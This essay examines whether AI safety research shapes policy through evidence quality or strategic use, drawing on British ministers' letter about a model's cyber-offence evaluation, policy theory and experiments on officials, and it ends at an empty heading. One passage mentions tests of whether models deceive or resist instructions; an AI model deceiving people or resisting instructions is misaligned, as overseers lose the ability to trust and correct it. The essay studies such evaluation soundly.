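# What determines whether AI safety research influences policy: the quality of the evidence or how it is used

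## Forms of influence and the theories that explain them

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and what developers and governments can do about it. It includes tests of what AI systems can do, experiments on how much they help people with dangerous tasks, and reviews that gather such results for officials. Legislators, ministers and regulators cite this work in bills, hearings, consultations and public letters, but it is much harder to establish whether it changes what they decide. Scholars of public policy have argued since the 1970s about what it means for a government to "use" research of any kind.

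One view is that research influences policy because of the quality of its evidence, meaning how strongly a study supports its claim. This depends on the study's controls, sample and measurements, whether anyone has replicated it, and whether it fits the claim the policy rests on. Another view is that influence comes from strategic use, in which someone chooses, times or cites research to advance a position they already hold. Strategic use often goes together with framing, which is presenting an issue through one aspect, such as security, ethics or economic competition. A third view is that neither matters much, because interests, access to officials and sudden events move policy, and research follows.

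### One set of tests and three readings

A British example from April 2026 shows why these views are hard to tell apart. Liz Kendall, the science and technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote an open letter to business leaders titled *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They warned that AI models were becoming able to find and exploit software weaknesses, work that used to need rare expertise. They relied mainly on a model evaluation, a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A research institute inside Kendall's own department had tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced on 7 April. The ministers wrote that it was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model the institute had assessed before.

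The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that required it to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

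That is fairly good evidence for a claim about small firms with weak defences, and rather less good for a claim about banks.

Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, drew on years of work with the US government to separate seven things people can mean when they say research influenced policy. Later writers mostly use three. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) credits Weiss with a division into instrumental, conceptual and tactical uses, and Alkin and King, in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, trace a near-identical set with "symbolic" in place of "tactical". Instrumental use means that research changes a specific decision. Conceptual use means that it changes how policymakers understand a problem, without deciding any one measure. Symbolic use means that officials cite research to justify a decision they made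 on other grounds.

The letter fits all of these. On an instrumental reading, the tests caused the ministers to write. They wrote within about a week of Anthropic's announcement and gave the results as a reason, and their advice to get the basics right and adopt the government's Cyber Essentials scheme matches what the institute recommended.

On a conceptual reading, the opening of the letter matters more. Most of it is meant to change how the reader pictures the threat, from a few skilled criminals to cheap and fast-improving software, and ministers who describe the threat this way to others have presumably come to see it that way themselves. Weiss thought this kind of use was common, and wrote in a 1977 article that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems".

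But the symbolic reading also has considerable support. The ministers conceded that the steps they wanted were the same ones the government already recommended against ordinary cyber attacks. They mentioned a cyber security bill that was in Parliament before Mythos became public, and they praised the institute as the most advanced capability of its kind in any government. A sceptic could conclude that they already had a campaign ready and that the tests gave them a new way to publicise it.

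The ministers' letter also presented the institute's findings more broadly and confidently than the institute had, and with rounder numbers. It omits the caveat about undefended networks, although The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported both the institute's reservations and a warning from the security technologist Bruce Schneier against overstating the immediate threat. The ministers also wrote that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every 4 months, compared with 8 months previously. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published the following month, concerns a narrower measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete in one suite of cyber tests. The institute had put the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and, internally, at 4.7 months in February 2026. Newer models had beaten both trends, but the institute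 was unsure whether a faster trend had begun.

A week after the ministers' letter, the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services, citing the same tests and referring to the ministers' letter. Ofcom described the model as "incrementally" more capable than its predecessors at exploiting vulnerabilities. The two letters count as two policy citations (references to research in a government, parliamentary or think-tank document), but they rely on the same set of tests and differ on how large the advance was.

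### The stages of policymaking

Influence can also differ by a policy's stage. Signé's (2026) Brookings Institution report, *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, distinguishes four stages that everyday talk about "policy impact" treats as one. During agenda-setting, an issue gains the attention of decision-makers. During adoption, they draft and pass a law, order or rule. During implementation, agencies turn the adopted rule into guidance, standards and enforcement. Policy evaluation means judging whether a rule in force works.

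Real policymaking is untidier than this. Harold Lasswell, who divided the process into seven stages in the 1950s, already thought of it as a cycle, and in 1972 Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen attacked the idea of identifiable stages. They described organisations as "collections of choices looking for problems". The stages are still useful for identifying where research could have had an influence and where it could not. The Mythos tests cannot have put the British cyber security bill on the agenda, since Parliament was already considering it, but they could have affected later amendments or the guidance that agencies issue once the bill passes.

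### Timing and policy entrepreneurs

The best-known account of why some issues reach the policy agenda and others do not comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe it as a theory of policymaking under ambiguity, meaning that people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently. The problem stream holds the issues competing for attention, the policy stream holds the proposals that experts and officials have been working on, and the politics stream holds elections, interest groups and the public mood. Occasionally a policy window opens, though it may close soon. A policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time, energy and money in achieving a change, then tries to couple the streams by persuading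 people that a favoured solution solves the current problem.

If Kingdon is right, a study's timing matters a great deal. Even excellent research would be ignored if it arrived when policymakers weren't paying attention, while adequate research would be cited if a policy entrepreneur already had it when the window opened. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2018) concludes that even "evidence-based policymaking" depends on framing a problem, having a solution ready and exploiting the moment when policymakers have the motive and opportunity to choose it.

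Quality still matters in this theory. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that long, continuous work behind the scenes accompanies the brief bursts of attention. Signé lists demonstrated technical feasibility, fit with prevailing norms and an acceptable cost among the conditions they set for success in the policy stream. Good research can help a proposal survive those slow years, but Kingdon denies that it makes the window open.

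Policy windows often open after a focusing event, a sudden, visible incident that draws attention to a problem. According to Signé, Thomas Birkland found in 1998 that such events do not open windows automatically, and that much depends on how clear the causes and harms are, whether the public already cares, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise.

Policymakers can also notice a problem without adopting a policy to address it. Nicole Herweg and her colleagues divide Kingdon's coupling into two stages. Problems and proposals meet in an "agenda window", and the proposal then has to get through a "decision window", where vetoes and party numbers count. This implies that a study can be useful in the first window and nearly useless in the second, where the remaining argument is about votes. For example, a dramatic test result gets an issue noticed, but it may not help a committee that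 is bargaining over which companies a bill should cover.

The framework's flexibility also makes it hard to test, because once a policy has passed, an analyst can nearly always find a window and an entrepreneur. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon or the standard later expositions, but only 334 of them claimed in their abstracts to apply the framework. The team also repeats an earlier review's complaint that researchers use Kingdon's terms without adopting his definitions. IPPA, an international association of public policy scholars, notes that researchers have applied the framework to every stage of policymaking except evaluation.

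### Expertise as authority and as ammunition

Kingdon's account covers when officials turn to research, and *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) examines why. Boswell accepted that government bodies sometimes use research instrumentally, to do their job better, but she also identified two symbolic functions. In its legitimising function, research lets an organisation show that it consults experts, which strengthens its claim to money or jurisdiction. In its substantiating function, research lends authority to one position in a dispute. An organisation seeking legitimacy can be nearly indifferent to the findings, while one seeking support for its position cares very much about whether the findings favour it and much less about how the researchers reached them.

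Boswell also set out when to expect each use of research. Organisations that the public judges by results should use research instrumentally. Those whose standing depends on what they say and decide should use it for legitimacy. Substantiating use should occur where a policy is contested and the contestants accept that technical evidence can settle the matter. A study does little to support a position when people regard the dispute as one of values, to be settled by popular support.

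Her test case was the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002 with the stated aim of improving policy through better data. Boswell interviewed nine officials, collected questionnaires from ten more, sat in on three meetings and read the documents. Much of what she found conflicts with that aim. The network expected to finish a study of voluntary return in November 2006, several months after the ministers' discussions that it could have informed. It published another, on reception systems for asylum seekers, when the relevant directive was already in force. Few of the directorate's staff knew that the studies existed, apart from the handful of officials who ran the network. Senior officials showed more interest in topics that might make national governments more receptive on issues where talks had stalled. Boswell acknowledged that she had picked a case where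 symbolic use was likely, and she called the study a "plausibility probe". It shows that a body can commission research, praise it in public and hardly read it, but not how often that happens.

She proposed three indicators for telling the functions apart: how closely the research programme follows the organisation's practical needs, how much decision-makers engage with the findings, and how eager the organisation is to publicise its use of research. An organisation that uses research instrumentally has no particular reason to publicise this.

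These indicators give conflicting results for the British letter. The ministers advertised their institute heavily, which suggests legitimising use. But the institute's work closely matches a question the department has to deal with, and the ministers' advice repeats the institute's, which suggests instrumental use. Publicity is also a weak indicator here, since it is the purpose of an open letter. Boswell expected national governments to be more interested than the Commission in the instrumental value of research, because they face public scrutiny of the results, though she suspected that symbolic functions pervade most departments anyway.

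### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

A more optimistic line of work comes from environmental science, where researchers asked why officials ignored some good assessments. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examined water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries, and concluded that information needs three attributes. It is credible if its users think it meets scientific standards, salient if it bears on a choice they face, and legitimate if they think the process that produced it was fair and considered their concerns. Salience includes timing, so it covers part of Kingdon's argument, but as a property of the information.

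Cash and colleagues' strongest claim is that a shortfall in any one attribute is enough to make an assessment fail, even if it does well on the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had scientific standing, but the governments that were its main audience had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. The early Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change worked hard at credibility, but participants from developing countries began to question it because so few of their scientists took part. A journal article on the same framework, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), puts the claim more cautiously, saying that efforts that raise all three attributes together are "more likely to be effective". This weaker claim is easier to defend, because Cash and colleagues held that thresholds exist but did not try to say where they lie. Without an independent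 measure of those thresholds, an analyst can explain any failure afterwards by finding an attribute that fell short.

The attributes also conflict with each other. Involving officials in the design of a study makes the study more likely to address their problem, but it also makes outsiders suspect that politics has shaped the science. The AI Security Institute faces this trade-off because it is part of a government department. Ministers can get answers to their questions quickly, but critics can ask how independent those answers are.

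Credibility, in this account, is the user's judgement of the evidence, which can differ from its quality. Cash and colleagues point out that users often cannot assess the science themselves, so they judge it "by proxy", from who took part, which organisation was involved and whether that organisation has been right before. A track record ties reputation to quality over the long run, but on a new question users may well trust a weak study from a famous institution over a strong one from an unknown group. If so, even officials who sincerely want to follow the best evidence will end up relying on the better-known source.

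### When interests, access and events do the work

In all the accounts so far, research plays some role in policy. The deflationary view holds that policy would have been the same without it.

Signé collects several reasons to take this seriously. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, writing in 1993, attributed long periods of policy stability to "policy monopolies", arrangements that control both how people define an issue and who takes part in deciding it. An outsider's study makes little difference until the monopoly breaks down. Shaleen Khanal and colleagues argued in 2025 that the largest technology companies now act as "super policy entrepreneurs" in all of Kingdon's streams at once. In their account, the companies promote some problems at the expense of others, offer their own platforms as solutions, and spend money on lobbying and research. A company that pays for studies and also lobbies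 for a bill can produce a correlation between the two even if no legislator reads the studies. Interested parties can also overload a regulator with technical submissions, a problem known as information capture. Experts can choose between informing officials and pressing one option on them, the choice behind Roger Pielke's typology of expert roles. Both issues come up mainly in public comments on proposed rules.

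Framing is hard to place among these forms of influence. Daniel Schiff's 2024 study of social media and the US Congress, which Signé also reviews, found that legislators' attention to AI follows public attention, but only when the public is discussing the economics of AI. Public discussion of AI ethics had no such effect, even though legislators' own interest in ethics was growing. One explanation is that the economic frame persuades legislators. Another, which Signé favours, is that policymakers pick out signals that match their existing priorities, in which case the frame doesn't change their minds. The study concerns public attention, so it applies to research only by analogy.

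On this view, Anthropic's announcement caused the April letter. The ministers opened their discussion of the evidence with it and also mentioned that OpenAI had expanded a cyber security access programme the night before. A government that sees two large companies make such moves will want to be seen responding, whether or not it has its own test suite.

### A worked illustration

A small calculation helps to show how these explanations fit together. The numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real official or study.

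Suppose an official will act if she thinks the probability of some harm is above 10%. Such a threshold comes from comparing costs: if the damage that action would prevent is ten times the cost of acting, then acting pays off whenever the probability exceeds one in ten. Suppose also that the strength of a study is its likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable its result is if the harm is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule then gives

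$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

An official who starts at 5% has odds of 1 to 19. A study with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises those odds to 4 to 19, a probability of 4/23, or about 17%, and she acts. A study with a ratio of 1.5 would raise her probability to only about 7%, and she would not act. Her colleague starts at 8%, or odds of 2 to 23. The weaker study raises those odds to 3 to 23, a probability of about 12%, and the colleague acts.

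| Starting probability | After the study with ratio 4 | After the study with ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 17% (acts) | about 7% (does not act) |
| 8% | about 26% (acts) | about 12% (acts) |

A study's influence also depends on how many people read it. Suppose that, out of 1,000 officials, 50 read the strong study and 600 read the weak one. If everyone starts at 5%, the strong study moves 50 people to act and the weak one moves nobody, however widely it circulates. If everyone starts at 8%, the strong study still moves 50, but the weak one moves 600. If some officials start at 5% and the rest at 8%, with each study's readers spread evenly between them, the weak study moves more people if more than one official in twelve starts at 8%. Use therefore matters more than quality when many people are already close to acting, but quality is indispensable when they are not.

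The other explanations fit the same arithmetic. A focusing event might raise people's estimates from 5% to 8% before they see any study, and almost any supporting study that follows will then look influential. If the official who started at 5% judges by proxy, she may mistake a weak study from a famous institute for a strong one, move to 17%, and act on the institute's reputation. Lobbying can leave beliefs unchanged but raise the threshold for action, by persuading officials that action would cost more than they had thought. At a threshold of 20%, the same official does nothing even after reading the strong study. The dispute over California's frontier AI bills is mainly about where the threshold should be. In that dispute, a California Assembly committee analysis quoted the International AI Safety Report on the dangers both of acting on limited evidence and of waiting for more.

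Repetition can have the same effect. Suppose an official starts at 5%, reads the weak study, and then sees it again in a regulator's letter. If she mistakes this for a second, independent finding, she will multiply her odds by 1.5 twice. That brings her to about 10.6%, above the threshold, even though the letter gave her no new evidence.

So far each study's strength has been fixed, but selective reporting reduces it. Suppose a test raises an alarm 60% of the time when a system is dangerous and 10% of the time when it is safe. An alarm from a single run then has a likelihood ratio of 6. Now suppose the testers make five independent runs and announce only that there was an alarm. The probability of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.4⁵, about 99%, for a dangerous system and 1 − 0.9⁵, about 41%, for a safe one, so the ratio falls to about 2.4. An official who initially gives the system a 5% chance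 of being dangerous will raise that to 24% if she treats the announcement as the result of a single run, when she should raise it to only about 11%.

The same five runs can even support opposite conclusions, depending on how much the official hears about them. Suppose exactly one run raised an alarm. If she hears about all five, her estimate that the system is dangerous should drop from 5% to about 1%, because that result is only about 0.23 times as likely for a dangerous system as for a safe one.

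The AI Security Institute did well by this standard because it reported all ten attempts on the corporate network, including the seven failures. How much selective reporting distorts the evidence also depends on the claim. A model does not capture a 32-step network by accident, so one success nearly proves that it can, whether or not the failures are reported. Omitting them would still have misled readers about how reliably the model succeeds. Many tests of whether a model tends to deceive or to resist instructions have a real rate of false alarms, and readers need the failures to interpret the results of any such test.

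### Inferring influence from a citation

To attribute a study's influence to its quality, we need evidence that officials treat strong and weak studies differently when the topic, messenger, timing and conclusion are the same. Randomised experiments can hold these factors constant. Outside experiments, the best sign is a decision that changes with the details of the research. For example, officials might change a legal threshold after researchers correct a measurement, or narrow a public claim after learning of a caveat. The ministers' letter is weak evidence for the influence of quality, since the ministers dropped the caveat and widened the claim.

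To attribute a study's influence to how it was used, we need to compare cases where its use differs but its quality is the same. If officials ignore a study for two years and then cite it in the month when a sponsor takes it up, its quality cannot explain the change. It also helps to know what people thought beforehand. A legislator who publicly supported a measure before the study came out, and who cites only the findings that favour it, is using the research strategically, even if the research is sound.

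Neither quality nor use explains a decision that would have been the same without the research. A study probably did not matter to the decision if governments adopt similar measures after an incident or a lobbying campaign whether or not they have relevant studies, or if the rule's text was written before the study cited to support it. The study could still matter at another stage. Because the calculation above multiplies quality by use, giving all the credit to one will often be wrong.

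Citations supply almost none of this information, and they are a skewed sample of how research is used. According to Boswell, organisations that want legitimacy publicise their use of research, while those that use it instrumentally have no need to, so documents will over-represent symbolic use. Conceptual use may leave no citation, because an official who has absorbed an idea over several years has no single report to name.

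Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ministers would cite their institute's tests 90% of the time if the tests had prompted them to write, and 80% of the time if they had meant to write anyway. The citation then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so seeing it should raise a reader's estimate that the tests prompted the letter from 50% to only 53%. A draft of the letter from before the tests would be far more informative, and so would an account from the officials who wrote it of what they would have done if Mythos Preview had scored no better than its predecessors.

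## Experiments on legislators and officials

A randomised experiment can sometimes separate a study's influence from the motives of the people who cite it, which citations cannot do. Researchers randomly choose which officials receive a piece of research, or which version of it. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the cause must be the research or the way it was delivered. However, researchers can rarely randomise anything important. Most of these experiments measure only whether an official clicks a link, states a belief or recommends a hypothetical programme, and only a few follow officials as far as a bill or a policy.

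### An email experiment on AI policy

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, ran such an experiment on AI policy. In late 2021, working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random. The message contained a narrative, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, only some background on the think tank and a link to its website. It also framed AI as a matter of either economic and technological competition or ethics. The competition narrative was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethical narrative was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

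Schiff and Schiff then measured whether anyone in the office clicked through to the story or fact sheet, registered for a webinar on AI for state legislators, or attended it that December. Compared with the control message, expert information increased engagement by 28% and narratives by 34%. They concluded that narratives were as effective as expert information, which surprised them because people in AI policy put so much weight on technical expertise. The choice of frame made no difference, and they report that this held regardless of party.

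Both percentages are relative to the control group, so their practical significance depends on how many offices would have engaged anyway. If, for illustration, 5% of control offices engaged and each type of content went to a third of the sample, or about 2,430 offices, then expert information would have raised engagement to 6.4% and narratives to 6.7%, a difference of about seven offices. With numbers like these, chance could produce a gap of a percentage point in either direction, which is not much smaller than the effect of sending either message. It would be reasonable to conclude that the two work about equally well, but the data would also be compatible with a moderate advantage for either.

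The experiment also did not test the effect of evidence quality, because Schiff and Schiff compared expert information with stories, not good expert information with bad. Aides could hardly have judged how sound a fact sheet was when they clicked on it, because they had not yet read it.

The null result for framing is in tension with Daniel Schiff's later finding that legislators' attention to AI follows public discussion of its economics but not of its ethics. The email experiment is better evidence about the effect of framing because each office was randomly assigned a frame, but it measured only whether offices chose to read further. Framing could still affect which harms a committee decides a bill should cover. Schiff and Schiff also did not test a frame about catastrophic risk.

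Offices in more professional legislatures, which have more staff and longer sessions, engaged more with both kinds of content. State legislatures that meet for only a month a year were harder to reach, even though they presumably have the greatest need for outside information. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI also engaged more.

All of this concerns an early part of agenda-setting, since opening a link doesn't commit a legislator to anything. The emails were about facial recognition and international competition, not research on the dangers of the most capable models, and Schiff and Schiff sent them about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If introductory material works best in states with little experience of the subject, as their results suggest, the same emails would probably attract less interest now.

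### Study quality when officials choose between programmes

Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, tested the effect of evidence quality much more directly, although not on AI. In November 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 1,713 people who worked for US cities and counties. In this kind of experiment, people choose between options whose features vary randomly and independently, so researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Participants saw pairs of hypothetical programmes in housing, criminal justice or employee wellbeing, with a table of 15 features for each, and said which, if either, they would recommend for pilot testing or for implementation.

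The features included most aspects of evidence quality: research method, sample size, statistical significance and whether anyone had replicated the result. They also included the programme's cost, the size of its effect, local politics and how well the programme fitted the city's existing work. The main results from Spohn and colleagues were as follows.

| Change in the description of a programme | Change in the probability of a recommendation |
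|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | 28 percentage points |
| Favourable political context instead of unfavourable | 8.9 points |
| Low cost instead of high cost | 5.7 points |
| Fits existing processes instead of needing new ones | 5.4 points |
| Statistically significant result instead of insignificant | 4.2 points |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | 2.2 points (not statistically significant) |

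The effect size in the top row is a study's finding, not a measure of its quality. A study may report a large effect because the programme works, or because the sample was small and the result was due to chance. Participants gave large effects the same weight whether they came from a randomised experiment or from a focus group, which is a discussion among a handful of people and cannot measure an effect in the usual sense. Replication also made little difference unless the new study found a larger effect than the original.

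Spohn and colleagues think a halo effect may explain part of this. Participants rated programmes with large effects about a third of a standard deviation higher on internal validity (how well a study shows that the programme caused the result), although nothing else in the description had changed. They also thought such results were more likely to hold elsewhere. So officials may care about quality and still misjudge it, because an impressive result makes the study behind it look more careful.

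The units used to report a result also affected officials' recommendations. Researchers can describe a cut in evictions from 10% to 8% as a fall of 2 percentage points or a fall of 20%. Officials were more than 10 percentage points more likely to recommend programmes with large effects when the description gave a percentage change than when it gave percentage points or a standardised measure. The choice of units therefore influenced officials several times as much as the choice between a focus group and a randomised experiment.

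Spohn and colleagues randomly asked some participants about pilots and others about implementation, and the results did not differ. Officials recommending only a pilot could have had a good reason to ignore the research method, since a promising but badly supported programme may be worth trying if the pilot will test it. The researchers also checked whether 15 features were too many, and found no systematic change in earlier trials with fewer than 10 or more than 20.

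The sample is a bigger worry. Only 0.7% of the people emailed took part. Of those, 71.5% were Democrats or leaned that way, and 2.5% held elected office. A recommendation in a survey also has no consequences for the respondent. Real officials who have to defend a programme in front of an opponent might pay more attention to sample size.

The figures for political context and existing processes measure organisational fit, not how well a study supports its claim. Spohn and colleagues cite earlier work by Linos, Stefano DellaVigna and Kim on which trial results US cities adopt, and why, as evidence that fit matters. They also used a language model to help review nearly 16,000 research documents and found that researchers rarely report political context, replication or cost, even though cities look for this information.

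### Sample sizes, confidence intervals and beliefs

Quality made more difference in Brazil, where officials had less other information to consider. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues recruited 764 municipal officials, about half of them mayors, at conferences in 2017 and 2018. They asked each official to estimate how much an early childhood programme would improve children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. They then offered the officials results from randomised trials of similar programmes, describing each trial only by its location and sample size. The large trials were in Colombia (1,420 participants) and across the United States (4,667), and the small ones were in Jamaica (130) and Michigan (123).

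Each official had 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could offer some of them in exchange for the results. On average they offered about 45 tickets, which Hjort and colleagues valued at roughly $36, and they offered about 9% more for the large trials than for the small ones. Some of the demand may have arisen because these officials had volunteered for a study about education, but that would not explain why they preferred larger samples.

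To see how the results changed people's minds, Hjort and colleagues used a standard rule for combining an old estimate with new data:

$$\text{new estimate} = (1-\pi)\times\text{old estimate} + \pi\times\text{study result}, \qquad \pi = \frac{V_{\text{old}}}{V_{\text{old}}+V_{\text{study}}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{old}}$ is the variance of the official's own estimate, which measures how unsure she is, and $V_{\text{study}}$ is the variance she attributes to the study. A less noisy study should get a larger weight $\pi$. On average, the officials gave large trials a weight of about 0.46 and small ones about 0.33.

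That difference looks too small if sampling error is the only reason to doubt a trial. An official who gives the Jamaican trial a weight of 0.33 is treating it as about twice as noisy as her own estimate. Sampling variance falls in proportion to sample size, and the Colombian trial was 11 times as large, so she should give it a weight of about 0.84. Hjort and colleagues also concluded from rough calculations that officials responded less to sample size than the rule predicts, though the researchers had not measured how unsure each official was.

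The weights are easier to defend if the official also doubts that any foreign result applies to her town, since more participants in Colombia cannot reduce that doubt. Suppose the doubt adds to every study a variance 1.1 times that of her original estimate. If the Jamaican trial's sampling variance is about equal to that of her original estimate, the weights of 0.33 and 0.46 are almost exactly right, and even a trial of unlimited size should get a weight of only 0.48. However, the officials gave no more weight to trials in Colombia and Jamaica than to American ones, and people who were thinking hard about whether results transfer to Brazil might have been expected to distinguish between them.

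Officials' final beliefs also depended a lot on which trial they happened to see. Both small trials raised the average estimate and both large ones lowered it. After seeing one result, officials shown the Jamaican trial expected an improvement of 0.51 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 for those shown the national American trial. For scale, an extra year of high school in Brazil produces an improvement of about 0.2 standard deviations. About a quarter of officials did not change their estimates, perhaps partly because they could only answer in steps of 0.1.

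In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) varied the precision of evidence separately from the result. Their 400 respondents were government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, recruited mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Each respondent assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a hypothetical school programme, then saw new results, including one 2 percentage points above or below their average expectation. Some saw narrow confidence intervals, which indicate a precise result, and others saw wide ones or none. Everyone then gave their probabilities again.

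People responded too little to the width of the intervals, and more to good news than to bad. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a perfect Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would. They could also make that person overconfident, with a range of likely values 31% narrower than the Bayesian's. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in these biases between officials and researchers, but the officials started out more optimistic and more certain, despite knowing less about the programmes.

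In a related experiment, people gave more weight to precision when they saw sample sizes than when they saw equivalent confidence intervals. The evidence was equally strong in both cases and only its presentation changed, so the experiment separates quality from delivery unusually well. It also suggests that people are indifferent to quality partly because they don't understand how researchers report it.

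Hjort and colleagues did not find the same preference for good news, which makes that bias less well established than the weak response to precision. Ignoring precision is a problem even without that bias. Vivalt and Coville point out that small studies are more likely to exaggerate an effect, especially when journals prefer striking results, and that small pilots often do better than the larger programmes that follow. An official who looks for the biggest effect and pays little attention to sample size will therefore tend to choose the findings least likely to hold up.

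### Responsiveness to the size of an impact

Spohn and colleagues found that large effects dominate officials' choices. But officials can rank programmes by impact and still respond to impact too little. Toma and Bell (2022) measured US federal employees' sensitivity to impact in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* reports a sample of 192 people from 22 agencies. Each person read about six hypothetical programmes and gave the highest cost at which they would support funding each one from their department's budget. Toma and Bell randomised how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it improved the outcome that ultimately mattered or only an intermediate one.

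An elasticity of 1 would mean that doubling a programme's impact doubled what an official was willing to spend on it. The officials' elasticity was 0.33, so doubling the impact raised the amount by only about 26%. Members of the public were even less responsive to impact, with an elasticity of 0.21.

This may not be a mistake, since an official might get most of her credit for launching a programme at all, however many people it helps. Toma and Bell therefore tested two aids that made the comparison easier without changing what the programmes did. Showing two similar programmes side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26. An "impact calculator", which converted the total cost into an annual cost per person, raised it by 0.20. With the calculator, doubling the impact would raise the amount by about 44%. The calculator used only numbers that officials already had, so preferences alone cannot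 explain the original elasticity.

The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* notes that officials who reported experience with programme evaluation were no more sensitive to impact than others. Toma and Bell, however, found that people with experience of this kind of funding decision were more sensitive. When they asked senior federal employees what prevented them from using evidence, the most common answers were uncertainty about how to act on it and difficulty interpreting its implications. They also cite research, including work by DellaVigna and his colleagues, that found organisational obstacles such as tight budgets and inertia.

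Toma and Bell did not test how officials respond to the quality of evidence, since they never told officials that one programme's figures were better supported than another's. But if an official barely reacts when the impact doubles, a better study that corrects the estimated impact from 1,000 people to 2,000 will not change her decision much either.

### Briefings that changed what officials did

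Hjort and colleagues also ran an experiment on a policy that mayors could adopt, sending letters that remind people to pay their taxes. At a convention for newly elected Brazilian mayors in late 2016, they invited about half of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a session on the letters. A presenter spent 45 minutes explaining the letters and the research on how well they work, and the mayors left with a printed summary. The researchers surveyed municipal officials 15 to 24 months later and found that attending the session had raised the probability that a municipality was sending such letters by 10 percentage points, from 32%. Only 38% of the invited mayors had attended, so being invited raised the probability by about 4 points.

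This is a clear case of instrumental use, because some towns adopted a policy they would not otherwise have had. The mayors may have been following good evidence. Both they and their tax officials changed their beliefs about the letters. The session did not make towns any more likely to offer financial incentives for paying on time, so it probably did more than raise a general interest in tax collection.

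However, no comparison group of mayors attended a session based on weak studies. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that recommending the letters without any evidence might have had the same effect. The session was also delivered very well. The national association of municipalities, which the mayors already knew and trusted, organised it, and Vivalt and Coville mention that the mayors received template letters as well. One of the studies the presenter relied on dated from 1996. Its quality had not changed in twenty years, but in 2016 a mayor in Brasília could hear about it from a trusted source and go home with a letter ready to use.

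Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) came closer to varying the content. He described the project on *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), a Niskanen Center podcast episode. In 2015, while working as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a state legislature, he briefed about 75 legislators, each on 4 bills he had picked at random from a set of 16. The briefings were short, with about a page of research. Legislators became 60% more likely to support a bill if he had briefed them on it, though from a low base. He estimated that he had to talk to 20 legislators to gain one cosponsor.

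Most of the briefings were favourable, so legislators may have been responding to a friendly visit, or to a reminder that the bill existed, rather than to the research. But one bill had a drafting flaw, and Zelizer's research on it was critical. Legislators who heard about the flaw became less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. A friendly visit should have raised support, so this result is better evidence that legislators responded to the content than all the favourable briefings combined. It comes from only one bill, though, and doesn't show whether they would have spotted a mistaken criticism.

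Trust in the source also mattered. Zelizer found larger effects when the person providing information resembled the legislator, and argued that legislators trust groups of experts with mixed politics. The briefings increased polarisation, even on veterans' issues, because they made legislators already inclined to support a bill more willing to back it but did not persuade those unlikely to support it.

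Legislators also got information second-hand. Those in this state shared offices, and when Zelizer returned in 2016, he studied the office mates of the people he had briefed. Combining both years, he put the effect on office mates at about 60% of the direct effect. On the same podcast, Christian Fong described a similar pattern in the US Congress. When a member joined a committee in the middle of a session, colleagues who had regularly cosponsored that member's bills voted with them about four more times over the session on the committee's subjects. Fong's study was not a randomised experiment, but his finding fits the argument that people judge research by its source. A colleague who copies a well-informed friend's position may never see the study behind it, and so be unable to judge its quality.

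One of the bills covered in Zelizer's briefings would have let students in military training keep a state scholarship for longer. It was pro-student and pro-military, but it failed because of its cost, perhaps as little as half a million dollars.

### From tax letters to catastrophic risk

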